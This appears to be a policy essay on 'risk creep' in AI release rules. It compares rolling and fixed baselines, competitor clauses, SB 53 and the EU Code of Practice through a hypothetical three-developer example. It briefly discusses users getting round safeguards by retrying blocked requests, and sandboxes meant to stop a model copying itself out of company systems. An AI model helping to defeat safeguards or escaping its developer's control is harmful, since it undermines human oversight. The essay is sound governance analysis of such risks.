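AI lacks some of the conditions that made creep rare in the simulation. Drugs can get better or worse from one trial to the next, but AI developers try to make each model more capable than the last, and many useful abilities are also dangerous. Better safeguards can offset the added danger, but a rolling baseline may give developers little reason to build them.

A model's risk can also grow after its release, as users learn to get more out of it or find ways around its safeguards. Suppose Alder's model adds 0.5 points at release, and that figure grows to 0.9 over the next six months. If Birch then releases a model that adds 0.3 points, the two reported increases total 0.8, but the risk has risen by 1.2.

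The effect of a small trial also depends on who bears the burden of proof. A drug company has to show that its product is not much worse than an existing drug, so a small, inconclusive trial usually counts against it. If an AI developer can release a model whenever its tests find no significant increase in risk, a small trial helps the developer. OpenAI's competitor clause avoids the worst of this problem, at least on paper, because it requires the company to judge that weaker safeguards will not meaningfully increase the risk.

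Badly run trials can also make two products look more alike than they are. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* explains that if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. A test of an AI model would have a similar flaw if many volunteers barely used the model assigned to their group.

In the simulation, the rate of creep hardly changed when companies compared an ineffective new drug with whichever older drug gave it the best chance of passing. But an AI developer can gain much more by choosing which rival's model to compare its own with. In the earlier example, Birch's unguarded model added 1.7 points if Alder's model had safeguards and only 0.2 if it didn't.

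### Models that remain available together

The comparison with medicine is weakest in how it treats older products. A new hip or drug largely replaces the old one for each patient who receives it. If a later product is better, doctors can switch to it, and the earlier decline no longer affects new patients.

Doctors try to choose the safest effective treatment, so a better product can reverse bio-creep. A safer AI model does little to reverse the risk from a dangerous one that people can still obtain, because a misuser looks for the most helpful model available.

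The total is harder to track when misusers combine models. Suppose two models with different strengths would each add 0.3 points alone but 1.0 together. The second release then adds 0.7 points, but its developer will report only 0.3 if it tests the model by itself. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. A developer entering a market with ten models would have to test ten pairs and 45 groups of three that include its own model.

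Medical regulators can stop sales of a whole class of products. According to FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, since 2016 no manufacturer has been allowed to sell a metal-on-metal total hip without premarket approval. This requirement came six years after DePuy's worldwide recall, but it meant that manufacturers could no longer justify one such hip by its resemblance to another. A similar order could work for hosted AI models, but not for published weights.

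Published weights are more like implants than drugs, because ending sales of an implant does nothing for people who already have one. UCSF describes patients who may need several more operations, and some who may end up using a walker or wheelchair. The number of faulty hip implants stops growing when surgeons stop implanting them, but anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make more copies.

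Medicine is also better able to detect growing harm. Joint registries could identify the ASR XL because they counted thousands of operations and many of the hips failed within a few years. Nobody can count AI catastrophes that way while they remain rare. Ten years without one would be 90% likely if the yearly risk were 1% and 74% likely if it were 3%, so a decade without a catastrophe after Alder's four releases would be only weak evidence of how much risk they had added.

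## Baseline rules that would change the incentives

We can compare baseline rules by applying each one to the same example and working out who bears the burden of safeguards, who avoids it and how high the risk goes. We can't choose a rule by trying several and waiting to see which works best, because even a decade without a catastrophe would be weak evidence of how large the risk is.

Alder, Birch and Cedar have the same model as before, with the same limit of 0.5 percentage points per release. The yearly risk starts at 1%. One unguarded model raises it to 3%, two to 3.2% and three to 3.3%. One guarded model raises it to 1.3% and two to 1.4%. We also assume that a third guarded model raises it to 1.45%, and that guarded models add almost nothing once an unguarded one is out.

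All five rules below prohibit a first release without safeguards. If Alder complies, Birch and Cedar have to install safeguards too, and the risk ends at 1.45%. The table shows what happens if Alder breaks the rule while Birch and Cedar do only what it requires of them.

| Rule | What Birch and Cedar must do | Who bears the cost | Yearly risk | Yearly risk if Alder later withdraws its model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
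| Fixed baseline | Install full safeguards | Birch and Cedar | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Access-counting baseline | Nothing | Nobody | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| Stay more protective than the rival | Slightly more than Alder | Almost nobody | Just under 3.3% | Just under 3.2% |
| Count only models with adequate safeguards | Install full safeguards | Birch and Cedar | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Shared cap of 1 point | Stay off the market | Birch and Cedar, in lost sales | 3.0% | 1.4%, once they release with safeguards |

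While Alder's model remains available, the five results differ by at most 0.3 points. Alder's own choice matters far more, since its unguarded release raises the risk by at least 1.55 points under every rule. No baseline for followers can undo that increase, so a good baseline is a poor substitute for preventing the first unguarded release. The baseline matters more if Alder later shuts its model down, because the risk then falls to 1.4% if Birch and Cedar kept their safeguards but stays near 3.2% if they didn't.

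### A fixed baseline for every developer

Under a fixed baseline, Birch and Cedar need the same safeguards whatever Alder has done. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) contains something close to this. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act's definition of that risk, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), excludes information that the public can already get in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data).

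Birch therefore can't leave a recipe out of its risk assessment just because Alder's model already supplies it, though it could if the recipe were in a public textbook. This baseline changes as books and websites change, which partly answers the complaint that fixed baselines go stale, but a rival's release doesn't change it directly.

A release could still change the baseline indirectly. If somebody gets a recipe from Alder's model and posts it on a public website, the website is a source other than a foundation model, so the exclusion, read literally, would cover the same recipe from Birch's model. But the exclusion covers only information. A model that patiently helps a novice work out why a reaction failed is giving help that a web page doesn't, and the act separately lists expert-level assistance with such weapons as a source of catastrophic risk.

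SB 53 also lets each developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards, so a company could comply with the act by following a framework that includes a competitor clause.

A fixed baseline may require safeguards that add little protection once a rival has released without them. In the earlier payoff game, safeguards reduce each developer's payoff by 3. After Alder releases without safeguards, Birch and Cedar would together give up 6 to keep the risk at 3.0% instead of 3.3%, whereas Alder could have prevented 1.7 percentage points of risk by giving up 3.

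Those safeguards still protect Birch's own users from accidents, and they will already be in place if Alder withdraws its model. But if Alder has published its weights and the only safeguard in question is refusing requests, the objection seems right, and a fixed baseline needs some way to change.

A regulator could move the baseline date for everybody at once, after a public review. It would first have to decide whether the current risk was acceptable, because moving the date from 2021 to 2027 would mean accepting the risk from everything developers released in between. If it routinely moved the date every year, it would have a rolling baseline with a one-year delay.

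### Access-counting and Europe's exemption for weaker models

An access-counting baseline spares Birch and Cedar from adding safeguards that achieve little. The European Union applies a narrow version of this baseline in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

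Commitment 6 of that chapter requires developers to protect their models from theft and unauthorised access. It exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is the same as for Google DeepMind's rule on security levels, which is that a thief would gain little.

The exemption is stricter than a general rule that counts existing access. It counts only published weights, which nobody can take back. A model that only equals the open one gets no exemption. The developer must also compare its model with a single version of a single model, so it can't combine several into a split predicate, as happened with the metal-on-metal hip.

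It is unclear, however, whether a model must be inferior at every dangerous task or only overall. If Birch's model is weaker overall than Alder's open one but better at virology, it is still worth stealing. The Code instructs developers to interpret its provisions in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk, which favours the stricter reading.

The exempted measures also include sandboxes that reduce the risk of a model copying itself out of the company's systems. Alder's published weights give thieves less reason to steal Birch's, but they don't make Birch's model less likely to escape. Birch would still have to deal with loss of control under the chapter's other commitments, though without this commitment's security measures.

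Critics of rolling baselines could point out that the exemption doesn't depend on whether the open model was safe to publish. One reckless release can relieve every developer with a weaker model of its security duties. A defender can answer that keeping those duties wouldn't undo the release, and that the money would be better spent on safeguards that still work. That answer is convincing only if developers spend the money that way, which the exemption doesn't require.

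### Staying more protective than the rival

OpenAI's competitor clause also requires its safeguards to remain more protective than the other developer's, but the least careful developer still determines how low the others can go. Suppose OpenAI's usual standard would block 90% of dangerous requests and Alder blocks 10%. Birch, following OpenAI's rule, could drop to 11%. Cedar could also drop to 11%, because it may compare itself with Alder instead of Birch. If a fourth developer then appears and blocks only 2%, all three could drop to 3%.

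The condition about overall risk does little to prevent such a fall, so the embarrassment of having to announce it may do more to prevent it.

The rule would be stronger if it required a larger margin. For instance, a developer might have to stay at least halfway between the rival's standard and its own usual one. With Alder at 10%, Birch would have to block at least 50%, and even if a rival had no safeguards, Birch would still have to block at least 45%. A wide margin is also easier to verify, because nobody could reliably show that Birch's safeguards were one percentage point better than Alder's.

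The halfway rule would work better if it measured how much dangerous help a persistent user ends up with, rather than the share of requests blocked, because a misuser can try again. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of being blocked, someone who tries ten times is almost certain to get through at least once, so blocking half the requests gives much less than half the protection. Even if each attempt has a 90% chance of being blocked, the chance of getting through at least once is about 65%. That measure should include whether the company notices the attempts and closes the account.

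### Counting only models with adequate safeguards

Another rule would count a rival's model towards the baseline only if it had adequate safeguards. Birch would then have to leave Alder's unguarded model out of its baseline. Birch's own model, if unguarded, would add 2 points to the original 1% and fail. If Birch released a guarded model instead, Cedar's baseline would be 1.3%, and an unguarded model from Cedar would add 1.7 points and also fail.

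The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* uses a similar idea. A developer can get lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model. The reference model must normally have been through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office must have received the report. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

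The new model must then score no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. It must not introduce a materially different way of causing harm or have any known difference in safeguards that materially increases the risk. Birch could therefore not cite a model with safeguards and then release its own without them. The requirements Birch avoids are mostly procedural. It doesn't need outside evaluators to test the model before release, and it may not have to update its report every six months or publish a summary.

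This relief will usually go to companies building on their own earlier models. The Code presumes that a developer knows enough about its own models. For another company's model, the developer must have all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. Birch will rarely have that information about Alder's hosted model. Alder may therefore get through the process faster with its second model than Birch does with its first. This helps established companies but gives nobody a reason to wait for a careless rival to release first.

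The Code shares a weakness with the 510(k) route for medical devices. A model already on the market when the chapter appeared in July 2025 can be a reference without having completed the full assessment. The Code limits this problem by requiring that there be no grounds for thinking the reference model's risks are unacceptable. But it doesn't make clear whether a model that received lighter treatment can become the reference for the next one. If it can, minor increases in risk could add up over a series of models.

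European rail's GAMAB rule requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing one, so its effect depends on what the baseline contains. Williams and colleagues quote a version that refers to the "existing state of the art". If that means the safest comparable model, Alder's good safeguards raise the standard for Birch. If it means any model already on sale, Birch's unguarded model passes because it is no more dangerous than Alder's.

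GAMAB also suits replacements better than additions. If a railway replaces an old signalling system with an equally safe one, passengers face the same risk as before. The method Chen and colleagues propose is also for replacements. But Birch's model doesn't replace Alder's, so releasing it can raise the total risk even if the two models are equally safe.

A baseline without Alder's model describes a world that no longer exists, so a regulator that used it to forecast the effect of Birch's release would wrongly predict an extra 2 points. But the regulator can use that baseline to decide whether to permit the release. Officials can record that Birch's unguarded model would probably add 0.2 points and still refuse it, because they don't want one unacceptable release to entitle anyone to another.

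This baseline still rises as guarded models accumulate. After three, it is 1.45%, and the next developer measures from there. The rule prevents careless releases from raising the baseline but doesn't limit total risk.

### A shared cap on added risk

A cap limits the total risk, so it can stop risk creep. Suppose the cap lets the whole industry add 1 percentage point, raising the yearly risk from 1% to no more than 2%. Suppose also that each guarded model now adds 0.3 points, perhaps because the models endanger different people. A fourth company, Dogwood, arrives after Cedar with an identical guarded model.

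| Developer | Points added so far | Yearly risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0.3 | 1.3% | Allowed |
| Birch | 0.6 | 1.6% | Allowed |
| Cedar | 0.9 | 1.9% | Allowed |
| Dogwood | 1.2 | 2.2% | Refused |

Dogwood has only 0.1 points left, so it has to remove another 0.2 or stay out. The burden has moved from the first developer to the last, even though Dogwood is no more careless than the others.

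American clean-air permits work in a similar way. In areas where the air is already cleaner than national standards require, the Clean Air Act allows pollution to rise by only a fixed increment above a baseline. New large plants generally use up this increment in the order they apply, so a late applicant may find little left.

If the cap is allocated by order of arrival, the rule itself gives developers a reason to hurry, separate from any market pressure. A company might even release a minor product to hold its place. Without a separate limit on each release, Alder could also weaken its safeguards, add the whole point allowed under the cap and leave no room for anyone else. The limit of 0.5 points would prevent that, but two developers that each used their full 0.5 points would still leave nothing for a third.

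The regulator could share the space in other ways. If four developers each got a quarter of a point, each would have to cut its model's risk from 0.3 to 0.25 points, but the regulator would have to know how many companies were coming. Permits that expire would let newcomers compete for space. Letting developers trade could also help. If removing another 0.2 points would cost Alder 1 and Dogwood 3, Dogwood could pay Alder 2 to do it. Both would be better off, and the risk would be exactly 2%.

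All this assumes that somebody can estimate the total risk. Unlike a pollutant in the air, a yearly risk of catastrophe can't be measured to a tenth of a percentage point. A workable cap would probably need cruder units, such as the number of services that offer a dangerous capability and how well each one restricts access. Even a crude count would show whether the total was growing.

A cap also works badly when a developer ignores it. If Alder releases without safeguards, the risk rises to 3%, which exceeds the cap and bars Birch and Cedar from releasing even guarded models. In the earlier payoff game, a first developer that skipped safeguards finished at most 7 ahead of its rival. Under a cap it would finish 10 ahead, because its rival would earn nothing. The cap is therefore the most profitable rule to break because it is the strictest with followers, unless the regulator can fine Alder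 heavily or take its model off the market. If Alder has published the weights, the regulator can only fine it.

### Measuring rivals' models from outside

Every rolling rule depends on knowing how much dangerous help rivals' models provide. Competitors are badly placed to find this out, and outside evaluators could do better. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* generally requires developers to have outside evaluators test their own models. The evaluators must have adequate access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards if appropriate, and the Code gives 20 business days as a suitable testing period for most risks. A developer may go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early and found no one qualified.

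An evaluator with that access at both Alder and Birch could compare the two models without showing either company the other's secrets. The AI Office is in an even better position, since developers must describe all their safety measures and their limitations in the reports they send it. If both companies have signed the Code, the office will have most of the evidence Birch lacks. But the Code sets out what developers must do and doesn't require the office to make the comparison.

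California's rules are weaker here. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe its approach to using third parties and disclose how far they were involved in assessing a model, but the act doesn't require it to use any. OpenAI promises outside testing of its models only when it considers the testing warranted and suitable testers are available.

Even good evaluators will produce a range of estimates. Suppose they find that Alder's release has raised the yearly risk to between 1.5% and 2.7%, and that an unguarded model from Birch would raise it to 3%. Birch would then add between 0.3 and 1.5 percentage points. If Birch may choose the estimate, it can pick 2.7% for the existing risk and pass. A cautious rule would use the lower figure, 1.5%, so that uncertainty about a rival counts against weakening safeguards. The Code takes this approach when it requires a wide enough safety margin to account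 for missing information about a reference model.

### Public notice and an expiry date

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends naming the baseline. A company that weakens its safeguards because of a rival should also disclose which rival model it used for comparison, what it changed and how much it expects the risk to rise. Otherwise outsiders can't check the comparison or notice that several companies are citing the same release.

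OpenAI's clause requires a public acknowledgement but sets no deadline. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A company that uses a competitor clause already in its framework hasn't changed the framework, so it might not have to publish anything under that provision.

Notice can also do harm. In the toxin case where only half the would-be poisoners knew about the rival's model, another developer's block kept successes to 24 or 25 per 1,000. If that developer announces that the rival's model gives the same help without restrictions, everyone may learn about it, and successes would then rise to 29 per 1,000 even if the developer keeps its block. The developer could then correctly argue that its block achieves little, but the announcement would have made that true.

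A developer could avoid this by telling the rival and a regulator first and publishing later. The rival might fix its safeguards in the meantime, and then no one would have a reason to weaken theirs. Similarly, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lets a developer delay publication of findings by outside evaluators who monitor its model after release. The delay may last up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk.

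Permission to use weaker safeguards should also expire, and the Code offers a precedent. If a safe reference model loses that status, developers that relied on it have six months to find another or complete the steps they skipped.

Six months is a long time to leave safeguards missing, though it may be reasonable for missing paperwork. If Alder withdraws its model while Birch and Cedar remain unguarded, the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 3.2%, compared with 1.4% if both had safeguards. Over six months, the risk is about 1.6% instead of 0.7%. A one-month limit would cut the extra risk from about 0.9 points to about 0.15, but Birch could meet it only if it had kept its safeguards ready to switch back on.

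An expiry date isn't enough under an ordinary access-counting baseline. Suppose Alder has withdrawn its model and Birch has to justify its weak safeguards again. Cedar's unguarded model is still available, so the risk without Birch would be 3.0%. Birch's model adds only 0.2 percentage points and passes. Cedar then makes the same calculation with Birch's model in the baseline, and it passes too. Each company can justify its release by pointing to the other's, even though Alder's original release is gone.

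To prevent this, the rule has to exclude models operating with weakened safeguards. Birch and Cedar would then both have to restore theirs, and the risk would fall to 1.4%. This fails if either company has published its weights in the meantime, so permission to weaken a hosted model's safeguards shouldn't extend to releasing the weights.

### A decision-maker other than the developer

Birch saves 3 if it concludes that Alder's safeguards are poor, so Birch shouldn't make that judgment. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders make the final decision and a board committee oversees them. Anthropic requires extra approvals when marginal risk plays a major role. These procedures can catch mistakes, but everyone involved has ties to the company that would benefit.

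Existing law does little to change this. Under the European code, developers judge for themselves whether a model's risks are acceptable, although the AI Office receives their reasoning and can assess whether they comply. Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of some risk assessments, but developers don't need its approval to release a model.

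An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum has the expertise to decide whether safeguards have become pointless, but its members would all save money by agreeing that they had. A regulator is the more obvious choice, despite the risks of slowness and capture. Slowness matters less if safeguards stay in place until the regulator rules. A three-month delay would then cost Birch some money and inconvenience some of its customers, while a mistaken approval could expose everyone to the 1.7 points that Alder's safeguards had prevented.

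A national regulator may have no power over Alder if Alder is based abroad and has published its weights. The regulator can still refuse to let Birch and Cedar follow Alder's example, which is all that most of these rules require. A shared cap requires more, because refusing Dogwood doesn't limit the total if Dogwood can release the same model from another country.
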